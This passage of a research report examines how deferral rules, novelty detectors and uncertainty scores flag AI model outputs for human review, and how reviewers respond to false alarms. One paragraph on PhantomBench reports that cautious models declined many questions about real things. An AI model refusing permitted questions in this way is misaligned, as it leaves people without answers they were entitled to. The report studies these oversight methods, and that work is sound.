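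1 − p > c

With c = 0.2, the model answers when it is at least 80% sure and defers otherwise. A threshold on softmax confidence implements this rule if the confidence is accurate.

A fixed cost ignores the fact that people find some cases harder than others. Learning to defer replaces it with the person's own expected loss. If the model is right about input x with probability p(x), the person is right with probability a(x), and a review costs c(x), the system should defer when

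1 − p(x) > 1 − a(x) + c(x)

In the table below, a review costs 0.05, so 20 reviews cost as much as one wrong answer.

| Case | Model right | Person right | Model's expected loss | Person's expected loss plus review | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel input that the model handles well | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.15 | Model |
| Familiar but ambiguous input | 60% | 85% | 0.40 | 0.20 | Person |
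| Squirrel shown to a cat-and-dog model | 0% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.10 | Person |
| Cat or dog blurred beyond recognition | 50% | 52% | 0.50 | 0.53 | Model |

In the top two rows, a novelty alarm sends the person a case that the model would handle better and leaves the model one that the person would handle better. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 assigns both cases correctly, but it also sends the person the blurred picture, on which the person is hardly more accurate than a coin toss.

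The calculation changes when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed tumour is 20 times as bad. If a model reports a scan as clear when there is a 5% chance of a tumour, its expected loss is 0.05 × 20, or 1. A radiologist who misses a tumour in 1% of such scans and raises a false alarm in 4% has an expected loss of 0.01 × 20 + 0.04, or 0.24. Both are right 95% of the time, but the scan should go to the radiologist if the review itself adds a loss of less than 0.76.

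Mozannar and Sontag's method learns the rule from past cases that have both a correct label and a person's answer. It adds one output, "defer", to the classifier's usual categories. During training, the loss for each example is

−log q(correct label) − [person was right] × log q(defer)

Here q is the softmax probability of an output, and the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore always raises the correct label, and raises "defer" only on examples that the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the outputs approach

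q(category k) = p_k / (1 + a) and q(defer) = a / (1 + a)

where p_k is the true probability of category k and a is the probability that the person is right. For the ambiguous picture in the table, the two categories get 0.60/1.85 and 0.40/1.85, or 32% and 22%, while "defer" gets 0.85/1.85, or 46%. The highest output is "defer", so the picture goes to the person. This version leaves out the cost of review, but Mozannar and Sontag note that it is easy to add.

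Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can also make better use of a small model's limited capacity. The model may do best to focus on the cases that people find hard and defer the rest to them. A classifier trained without the deferral rule uses part of its capacity on cases it will later defer.

*Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system for medical images that applies the idea without retraining the diagnostic model. CoDoC uses the model's confidence scores, clinicians' past opinions and the true diagnoses to learn at which scores the clinician tends to do better than the model. On British breast-screening records, it reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% compared with the standard process of two readers and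 an arbitrator, without missing more cancers.

Those results come from a retrospective simulation. The researchers combined the model's answers with opinions that clinicians had already given in ordinary practice, so no clinician worked through a queue of deferred cases. CoDoC's rule also uses only the score, so it treats a scan with an unfamiliar disease the same as a healthy scan if both get the same score.

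### Are people better on novel inputs?

A novelty alarm makes the most sense if people stay accurate on inputs where the model becomes less accurate. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested this with online workers and simple models on three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime, and identifying a person's profession from a short biography.

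Liu, Lai and Tan trained the models for the two crime tasks only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and used younger defendants as the novel inputs. For the biographies, they trained on texts of at least 281 characters and used shorter ones as the novel inputs. The table shows the accuracy of people and models working separately.

| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, novel | Model, novel |
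|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The models lost most or all of their lead over people on novel defendants, but people gained little from this because they also did worse. Sending every novel case to a person would have raised accuracy on those cases by 0.9 percentage points in the pretrial task, but lowered it by 1.6 points for reoffending and 8.2 points for professions. Even the pretrial gain amounts to only nine fewer wrong answers per 1,000 reviews, so the reviews would be worthwhile only if 1,000 of them were less of a burden than nine wrong answers.

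People who had the model's help did worse than the model alone on familiar inputs and did not reliably beat it on novel ones. In the pretrial task, they did what a reviewer should do and agreed with wrong predictions less often when the defendant was novel, but they showed no such improvement in the biography task. Participants found the model's help more useful when an interactive display let them change a defendant's details and watch the prediction change, but their decisions were no more accurate.

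These predictions were difficult for people without legal training, and age or text length is a mild form of novelty. A person would have a much larger advantage with a squirrel. The experiment still shows that novelty alone is a poor guide to whether a person or the model should decide. People and models also sometimes fail on the same images.

### What a deferral rule has to know

A deferral rule that compares a person with a model needs sound estimates of both. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, worked out how precise those estimates have to be. They treat estimates as calibrated when they match reality within groups of inputs. An estimate that is right on average for a large group can still be wrong for every smaller group inside it.

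Suppose a model is right on 80% of the scans in each half of a set, and a doctor is right on 95% of one half and 70% of the other. The doctor's average is 82.5%, so a rule that uses only the averages would send every scan to the doctor. Sending the doctor only the half with 95% accuracy and leaving the rest to the model would raise overall accuracy from 82.5% to 87.5%.

Nalisnick and colleagues proved that a rule of this kind minimises errors if and only if its groups are fine enough to separate the inputs where the person is better from those where the model is better. The proof assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated and that exact ties are negligible. The system can learn to tell the two halves apart if they come from different scanners. But if they differ because the doctor has treated some of the patients before, the images contain no sign of it, and no rule based on the images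 can reach 87.5%.

A person's private knowledge is a major reason to ask for their opinion, but it also makes it harder to predict when that opinion will help. If the system could predict the person's judgements in enough detail, it might not need the person. Nalisnick and colleagues see less of a problem in combining the person's opinion with the system's, since the person's answer then includes what they privately know. But the person has to look at every case, so this doesn't save any of their attention.

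A novelty score doesn't include an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy. An operator could partly make up for this by recording how often reviewers are right on flagged and unflagged cases, then adjusting the threshold.

### The reply for novelty alarms

Supporters of novelty alarms can answer that deferral rules depend on estimates that are least reliable when the input is novel, because the model's confidence and the record of the person's accuracy both come from past cases. If a squirrel gets a softmax confidence of 98.7%, a deferral rule puts the model's expected loss at 0.013 and leaves the case to the model, although the true loss is 1. On this view, a novelty flag is a warning that these estimates may not apply.

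The evidence partly supports using a novelty score to pick cases for review. Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration worsened as distortion grew, and Li and Hoiem found many more confident errors in an unfamiliar age group. The errors that PairAudit added in its four main tasks were also on unseen attacks. But softmax confidence ranked errors better than Mahalanobis distance, a novelty score, in all of Jaeger and colleagues' tests with corrupted images or new subtypes of known categories.

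Both findings can be true because ranking and calibration are different. A review queue only needs the model to be less confident in its errors than in its right answers, and that order can hold even when a shift makes the confidence percentages wrong. A deferral rule compares the model's percentage with the person's, so wrong percentages are more likely to affect it.

An operator can use novelty to correct the estimate instead of treating it as a reason for review in itself:

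P(right) = (1 − n) × confidence + n × r

Here n is the probability that the input is novel, and r is the model's accuracy on novel inputs. If the model is 98% confident, n is 40% and r is 30%, the estimate falls to 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 71%. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time and a review cost of 0.05, the case should go to the reviewer. If r is 95% instead, the estimate is 97%, and the case does not need review. Pohland and Tomlin's product of two probabilities is the special case where r is zero, which suits new categories but underestimates accuracy on drawings and brightened photographs.

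Reviewers can estimate r, which can't be estimated from familiar data. If they check 50 randomly chosen flagged cases and find three errors, the model probably handles this kind of novelty well, and reviewing the flagged cases takes time that other cases need. If they find 30, flagged cases should get a larger share of the queue. PairAudit's preliminary check follows the same logic and took between 5% and 7% of the review budget in the four main tasks.

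## Can these detectors flag language model outputs for review?

Detectors can flag many of a language model's errors, but most of their scores measure uncertainty, because there is no workable test of whether a prompt is novel. The best-known score, semantic entropy, catches answers that change between attempts but misses errors that the model repeats every time. For agents, which work through a task in many steps, the scores tested so far provide little information until the task is almost finished.

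### Why novelty is hard to define

The cat-and-dog classifier's training photographs are known, but a language model learns from a vast amount of text that its developer often keeps secret, so an outsider can't tell whether a subject was in it. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls it impractical to estimate the training-data statistics that many detectors need. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch on stories without typing errors, so that misspelt words are new to it.

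The exact wording of a long question is also often new, even if its subject appears in thousands of documents. Researchers therefore often search the training data for the subject's name instead of the whole question. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) does this for Pythia, a family of models trained only on The Pile, a public text collection. The median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name at most twice.

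Language model outputs are also harder to score than a classifier's, which come from a fixed list, because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. An agent's input also changes as it works, since every web page it opens becomes part of the input to its next step. A task that starts with inputs similar to the training data may have quite different ones 20 steps later.

Even a perfect novelty test would miss outdated answers. A question about who holds a certain office may be familiar, but the model will name the previous holder if someone new took office after training. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the model's uncertainty doesn't reflect such changes.

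### The probability of the text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it gives every possible next token a softmax probability. The natural counterpart of softmax confidence is therefore the probability of the whole text, which researchers usually express as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability the model gave to token t. If every token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. A lower perplexity means more predictable text.

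Predictable text can be false. Suppose a model invents a novelist's birthplace in a sentence of 16 tokens. The town had a probability of only 20%, but the other 15 tokens are grammar and stock phrases with a probability of 95% each, so the sentence's perplexity is 1.16. A true sentence in less common wording, with a probability of 70% for each token, has a perplexity of 1.43 and looks more suspicious.

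Perplexity is also poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and then gave it articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Perplexity distinguished the new articles from the BBC ones with an AUROC of 42%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", which is fluent but unrelated to the news.

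### Distance between embeddings

Ren and colleagues got much better results from Mahalanobis distance. They averaged the model's final-layer activations over a text's tokens to get one list of numbers, called an embedding. Since there are no categories, they computed one mean and covariance for the training articles and another for the training summaries. The relative version subtracts the distance to general web text. The table shows the AUROC for detecting novel sources from the summaries.

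| Novel source | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* (near) | 42.4% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Other news publications (near) | 66.5% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Casual chats (far) | 85.1% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

In translation, the relative distance detected legal texts poorly, with an AUROC below 40%. These texts shared many words with the training data.

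Ren and colleagues also had people rate the summaries from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with the scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On BBC articles alone, τ was 0.26 for perplexity and 0.05 for relative distance. On a mix of familiar and novel articles, it was 0.30 for perplexity and 0.39 for relative distance, and combining the two scores raised it to about 0.42. Relative distance helped identify which sources the model handled badly, but it was almost no help in finding the bad summaries of BBC articles. With image classifiers, too, a score that detects novel inputs can miss errors on familiar ones.

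These results come from models with one task and a known training set, which a general chatbot doesn't have. Generated text also fits the method's assumptions poorly. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that the text's embeddings can form several clusters, so a single mean describes them badly. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring the distance for each token, using only tokens from high-quality answers as the reference. That score measures how much an answer resembles earlier good answers, which is closer to what a reviewer needs, but someone has to judge those answers first.

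### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out to catch what they call confabulations: answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, in that they change when the model runs again with a different random seed. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
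2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

semantic entropy = −Σ_c P(c) log₂ P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c. If the model's supplier doesn't reveal probabilities, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

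One of their examples is the question of which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers G12D. Suppose it gives ten answers, each worded differently:

| Meaning of the ten answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 say G12C (right) | 3.32 bits | 0 |
| 5 say G12C, 4 say G12D, 1 says G12V | 3.32 bits | 1.36 bits |
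| 10 say G12D (wrong) | 3.32 bits | 0 |

Entropy over wordings is the same in every row, so it can't be used to choose which outputs to review. Semantic entropy correctly flags the middle row and passes the top one. But it also wrongly passes the bottom row, just as an ensemble misses an error that all its members share. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help with systematic errors.

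The method can also group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others, the method put these answers in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

### How well the scores separate right from wrong

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy tells wrong answers from right ones across 30 combinations of models and question sets. It had an AUROC of 79%, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning.

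In later tests, the result depended on the questions and the kind of error. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compared semantic entropy with text probability on three subjects. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that varied between samples from errors that stayed the same in the main answer and 15 further samples.

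| Test | Semantic entropy | Text probability |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 66% |
| Biomedical questions, same model | 74% | 66% |
| Medical questions, same model | 69% | 69% |
| Errors that vary, four models | 82–92% | 65–86% |
| Errors repeated in every sample, same four models | 36–54% | 46–63% |

The extra sampling did not help detect this model's errors on medical questions, where a review alarm would be most valuable. When the model repeated the same wrong answer in every sample, semantic entropy was mostly worse than guessing at flagging the error, because those answers never varied while some correct ones did.

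Repeated errors may also make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. A second model can help detect repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. Adding a second model's internal features to a trained error detector raised its AUROC on repeated errors in every test, though such a detector needs labelled examples.

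Errors are even harder to detect in long answers, because a model builds on what it has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked claims made by small Qwen3 models against the web. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, and there were nearly four times as many of these later false claims as first ones.

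Other evaluations are similarly mixed. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports AUROCs for semantic entropy on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family ranging from 45% on school mathematics to 75% on trivia. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the figure for Gemma 3 12B fell from 80% to 71% when the questions involved other sources of uncertainty besides missing knowledge. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores, including Mahalanobis distance, on four tasks. They found that uncertainty was often only weakly linked to unsupported statements, and that the ranking of the scores changed from task to task. Their three models were small and old. Most of the other models covered here are small too, partly because many scores need token probabilities that suppliers of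 the strongest models don't reveal.

### Questions about things that don't exist

An invented subject is almost certain to be new to a language model. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They tested whether models declined to answer, which amounts to testing whether the models flag these cases themselves.

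Among six widely used open models, Gemma 3 12B treated nonexistent things as real 73% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 7% of the time. On average, the models failed on 16% of questions that asked whether the thing existed and 33% of those that asked what it meant. Larger models and reasoning models were often no better than small ones. The cautious models also tended to decline more questions about real things, so part of their success came from declining more readily rather than from better detection.

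### Agents and requests for help

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most scores were designed for a single question and answer, and that methods for agents remain unsettled. Some of the older scores do no better than chance (an AUROC of 50%) when applied to agents. In customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports AUROCs of 21% and 30% for text probability and about 50% for the agent's stated confidence.

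Stated confidence did better on web research, but only at the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on five open models state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. At the last step, it separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 85%. Halfway through, no score they tested exceeded 60%, and at 90% of the way all were still below 70%. One reason is that early confidence often refers to a line of search that the agent later abandons for another. On one set of questions, agents made such a switch in 87% of runs. Stated confidence could therefore flag a finished research report for human review, but the flag would come too late for an agent that does something irreversible midway.

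An agent can also call in a person by asking a question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed or muddled. Agents could ask for the facts, and a language model playing a colleague supplied them if the question targeted them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, but 39% when it had to ask. It asked about 61% of the missing or muddled facts, and 54% of its questions targeted one. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of them and solved 5% of the tasks. On programming tasks, all four models tested solved fewer than 10% when they had to ask. These models date from early 2026, and the skill seems trainable, since a smaller model improved after training that rewarded well-aimed questions.

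Real people correct an agent's mistakes less reliably than simulated users do. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. In sessions with 19 people, 43% of human replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. The agents also had trouble telling which facts mattered, uncovering 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32% to 41% of those that wouldn't.

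### PremiseCheck: checking claims for error

Another approach is to check a text's claims against a source, rather than measure novelty or uncertainty. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) applies this to peer review, where comments by human or AI reviewers sometimes misstate what a paper says. A language model first rewrites each comment as up to six explicit premises, without seeing the paper. A cheaper model then reads the paper and estimates the probability that each premise is true. The lowest probability becomes the comment's score, so one false premise is enough to flag it.

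Song and colleagues simulated how a person might use the flags on reviews of language-processing papers, where 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. Among the 5% of comments that PremiseCheck rated most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random sample, so roughly one flag in seven to ten was right. They also simulated an editor who reads the three most suspicious comments on each paper. When a paper's reviews contained at least one error, the editor would find one 40% of the time with PremiseCheck, compared with 29% when GPT-5.5 judged each comment as a whole. No real editor took part, and the simulation assumes that a person recognises every error they read.

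PremiseCheck's advantage over GPT-5.5 hardly shows in AUROC. When each comment was scored separately, PremiseCheck's AUROC was 63% to 69% across three fields, about the same as GPT-5.5's. But the 5% of comments that GPT-5.5 ranked highest, which a reviewer with little time would see, contained only slightly more errors than a random selection.

The flag also comes with a specific claim to check. One reviewer had complained that a paper didn't summarise its takeaways. PremiseCheck gave that premise a probability of 4%, and the paper's authors had replied that every experiment section ended with a summary. An editor can settle such a point by opening the paper, whereas a high perplexity or semantic entropy score doesn't show which claim to check. The method only works when there is a source to check against.

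## How many flags are false, and how does that change the way people check?

When novel inputs are rare, most flags are false, even if the detector is good. In laboratory studies, people who get many false alarms respond more slowly or start ignoring them, though the problem shrinks when they can easily check whether an alarm is true. Flags can also draw attention away from unflagged errors, which can cancel out the benefit of flagging.

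### Why most flags are false

Suppose a model receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel. Its detector flags 40% of the novel inputs and 5% of the familiar ones. Reviewers get 40 real flags and 495 false ones, so 7.5% of the flags are real. The other 60 novel inputs pass without a flag.

An operator who is worried about those 60 misses can lower the threshold. If the detector then flags 95% of the novel inputs and 50% of the familiar ones, it misses only five novel inputs, but reviewers get 5,045 flags, of which 1.9% are correct.

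The share of flags that are real depends on three numbers:

share real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of inputs that are novel, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In the table, d is fixed at 40% and f at 5%, and only π varies.

| Novel inputs per 10,000 | Real flags | False flags | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 47% |
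| 100 | 40 | 495 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |

The top row is close to the mix of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs in some benchmarks, such as the SSB-hard test in OpenOOD v1.5. A detector can look precise on such a test and still send reviewers mostly false alarms once deployed.

Better detection does little to raise the share of flags that are real. If the detector caught all 100 novel inputs at the same 5% false-alarm rate, 17% of its flags would be real. At a detection rate of 40%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4% for half the flags to be real.

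Collision-warning systems in cars have the same problem. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) point out that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings will be true, even if the system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate.

A false novelty flag can still be useful, because the model may be wrong about a familiar input. If it is wrong about 20% of the 495 flagged familiar inputs, reviewers find another 99 errors. If it is also wrong about all 40 flagged novel inputs, 26% of the flags are on wrong answers.

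Alarms that look for errors directly involve the same trade-off. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI judges flag possible problems in AI-generated video adverts and people accept or reject each flag. Reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 pronunciation flags. For problems with how the product looked, the team tested the judge on 120 scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output, and 46% of its flags were right. With a stricter setting, 71% were right, but the judge caught only 15 of the 29 defective scenes. The team chose the looser setting because a false flag takes one click to reject, while a missed defect can reach customers.

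### Letting reviewers' answers set the threshold

A threshold set using only familiar inputs controls the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) notes that thresholds that accept 95% of familiar inputs also let through between 60% and 96% of novel ones in the original OpenOOD benchmark. The paper calls these misses "false positives". At 96%, the detector catches 4% of novel inputs, slightly fewer than randomly checking 5% of all inputs would. Newer networks do better, but their miss rate still depends on novel inputs that the operator has not yet seen.

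Their remedy is to learn the threshold from the people who review the flags:

1. At the start, every input goes to an expert, who labels it familiar or novel.
2. The system uses these labels to estimate, for each possible threshold, what share of novel inputs would pass without a flag. It adds a safety margin, which shrinks as the expert finds more novel inputs.
3. It chooses the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while keeping the estimate plus the margin at or below a limit, such as 5%.
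4. From then on, the expert labels every flagged input and a random share of the others, and the system keeps updating the threshold.

In the experiments, the expert checked a random 20% of the unflagged inputs, so each novel input found among them counted five times in the estimate, to represent those that nobody checked. Without these random checks, the system would learn only about the novel inputs it already flags.

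An earlier version by Lin, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2022), in *Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human-in-the-Loop*, tried to reduce the expert's work by asking only about inputs whose scores were close to the threshold. With energy scores, this reached a good threshold faster than asking about the same number of randomly chosen inputs. But a novel input that looks very familiar to the detector has a score far from the threshold, so the expert would never see it.

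The later method comes with a proof that, once the expert has seen enough novel inputs, the miss rate stays within the limit from then on, with a probability that the operator chooses. The proof applies to any novelty score whose distribution doesn't have very heavy tails. It also assumes that inputs arrive independently, that the expert's labels are correct and that the kinds of novel input don't change, although novel inputs may become more or less common.

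In the experiments, the researchers set the target probability at 80% and used a smaller margin than the proof requires, with constants chosen by simulation. The miss rate stayed within 5% as long as the kind of novel input didn't change. When a new kind appeared, the miss rate could exceed 5% until the system adapted. Using only the most recent novel examples shortened this period but left less data for choosing a precise threshold.

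The method needs a lot of labels before it saves any work. In a test with artificial scores, where 20% of inputs were novel, the expert had to label 1,770 inputs before any could skip review. When 2.5% were novel, the expert had to label 14,167. Each total includes about 354 novel inputs. If the same number is needed when only 1% of inputs are novel, an operator would have to review about 35,400 cases first, more than three times the 10,000 in the example.

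Limiting misses also does not limit false alarms. The artificial scores in that test followed two well-separated bell curves, with an AUROC of 98%, but keeping misses to 5% still means flagging 11% of familiar inputs. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were novel, the detector would raise about 1,180 flags, and only 8% of them would be for novel inputs. With about 1,760 random checks added, experts would still look at nearly 30% of all cases.

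### How people respond to false alarms

People can depend on an alarm by responding when it sounds, which researchers call compliance, and by assuming all is well when it is silent, which they call reliance. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, describe the usual expectation that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. The drop in compliance is known as the cry-wolf effect.

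Eye-tracking in a simulated drone flight fitted this pattern. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) found that an aid prone to false alarms made people slower to turn their attention to the system the alarm was about. An aid prone to misses drew their eyes away from their other task of searching the ground.

A later experiment suggests that false alarms do wider damage than misses. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which went out of its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid. The other two had aids that were right 60% of the time, one making only false alarms and the other only misses. The students knew which kind of mistake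 to expect.

| Aid | True alarms | Detection (d′) | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.91 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 3.20 | 0.41 seconds |
| Gave false alarms | 40 of 72 | 2.04 | 1.69 seconds |
| Missed failures | 8 of 8 | 2.61 | 0.37 seconds |

The d′ score measures how well people told failures from normal readings, and zero means they did no better than guessing. Response times are for true alarms in the three aided groups and for the matching failures in the unaided group.

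The students whose aid gave false alarms were worse at detecting failures than those with no aid. They also did worse at the joystick task, even before any alarm had sounded. Their aid never missed a failure, so they had no reason to watch the gauge while the aid was silent, but they apparently watched it anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole system. Misses did not make people less willing to act on an alarm.

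Wickens and Colcombe found a more favourable result. Student pilots did a steering task while watching for aircraft on a collision course, with an alert that was right about 75% of the time. In one experiment the alert gave as many false alarms as misses, and in another it gave four false alarms for every miss. The pilots in the second experiment heeded the alert less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. One possible reason is that an aircraft's path becomes clearer with time, so a slower response can be better. The alarms were also more often true (42 of 58) than those given to the false-alarm group in the gauge experiment (40 of 72) or those from the novelty detector in the example (40 of 535).

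In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies and found that people did better with an aid than without one if it was right more than about 70% of the time, and worse if it was right less often. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation that reviews this research, describes their influential finding.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to novelty alarms because it also counts the inputs that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. The detector with 535 flags classifies 9,445 of the 10,000 inputs correctly, or 94%, although more than nine in ten of its flags are false. A detector that never raised a flag would be right 99% of the time. Laboratory studies rarely have this problem because researchers make the events being detected much more common than they usually are in real life.

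In Schuler's analysis of earlier experiments, people were more likely to follow an alarm without checking when a larger share of alarms was true, and to trust silence when a larger share of silences was correct. Some people follow alarms about as often as the alarms are true, which is called probability matching. If reviewers carefully checked a random 7.5% of the flags in the example, they would find three of the 40 novel inputs.

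Whether people can check an alarm also makes a large difference. Schuler summarises four experiments from 2014 by Manzey and colleagues, in which people ran a simulated chemical plant and between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. When participants had no way to check, many ignored alarms that were usually false. When they could look up the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took extra effort. But they began to ignore alarms again when their other work became harder.

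This is fairly encouraging for image review, because a person can usually check a flagged picture of a squirrel by looking at it, but less so for cases that need specialist knowledge or for reviewers who have other duties or little time, as they might in combat.

People can also make mistakes by believing false alarms. The students in the gauge experiment agreed with 35% of them. In the advert study, reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's product findings, although only 46% of its flags had been right in the separate test. Agarwaal and colleagues note that the adverts probably contained more defects than the test scenes, so they can't tell how much of this trust was misplaced. Even a low error rate matters because there are so many false flags. If reviewers wrongly overrule the model on one in ten of the 495 false flags, they add about 50 errors, while only 40 flags mark novel inputs they could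 correct.

### Errors that have no flag

In the advert study, several people often reviewed the same scene with the AI's findings on screen. Of the 29 problems the AI had not flagged, 26 were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged.

Nearly all these scenes had three reviewers. The patterns for unflagged and flagged problems are what we would expect if each reviewer independently had about a 10% chance of marking any given unflagged problem and about a 78% chance of marking any given flagged one. At those rates, all three reviewers would miss 73% of unflagged problems.

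These estimates are rough, and they don't prove that the missing flags caused the misses. The problems the AI overlooked may also have been harder for people to see. Nobody labelled these scenes independently, so some of the solitary marks may be mistakes, and some of the agreement on flagged problems may come from reviewers following the AI.

Flags can have a large effect on the catch rate, the share of a model's errors that people correct. Suppose reviewers correct 30% of errors without flags. A detector then flags 40% of the errors, and reviewers correct 70% of those, which is 28% of all errors (0.4 × 0.7). The rest of the catch rate depends on how many of the 60% of errors without a flag they correct.

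| Chance of correcting an unflagged error | From flagged errors | From unflagged errors | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as before | 28% | 18% | 46% |
| 10% | 28% | 6% | 34% |
| 0% | 28% | 0% | 28% |

If people check as carefully as before, the flags raise the catch rate by 16 percentage points. If they stop checking unflagged cases, the catch rate is two points lower than it would be without a detector. The catch rate is the same with or without the detector when people have a 3.3% chance of correcting an unflagged error.

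False alarms make the break-even point harder to reach. If reviewers tire of them and correct only 50% of flagged errors, those corrections cover just 20% of all errors, and reviewers have to correct 17% of the unflagged errors to do as well as they did without flags. If they correct only 10% of the unflagged errors, they correct 26% of all errors, which is fewer than they corrected without flags.

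A lower catch rate can still be worthwhile, because reviewing 535 flagged cases and catching 28% of the errors takes far less work than reviewing all 10,000 and catching 30%. The danger is that an organisation pays for full review, or promises it to others, while reviewers look carefully only at the flagged cases.

People don't always become complacent about unflagged cases. The students who knew that their aid missed failures caught about 95% of the ones it missed. But the aid missed a failure in 32 of their 80 trials, and the screen showed them after each trial whether they had been right. In the example, only about one in 158 unflagged inputs is novel (60 of 9,465), and a reviewer may never find out about the misses.

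People may grow comfortable with not checking items that a system judges safe. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 graduate students search X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items with an automated aid. In one mode, the system hid every bag it judged safe. Participants whose aid was right 70% of the time found this mode unacceptable. Those whose aid was right 90% of the time rated it above the modes that showed every bag, although it would hide about three of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 bags. Each group had only six people, and most of these differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

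### Checking cases without a flag

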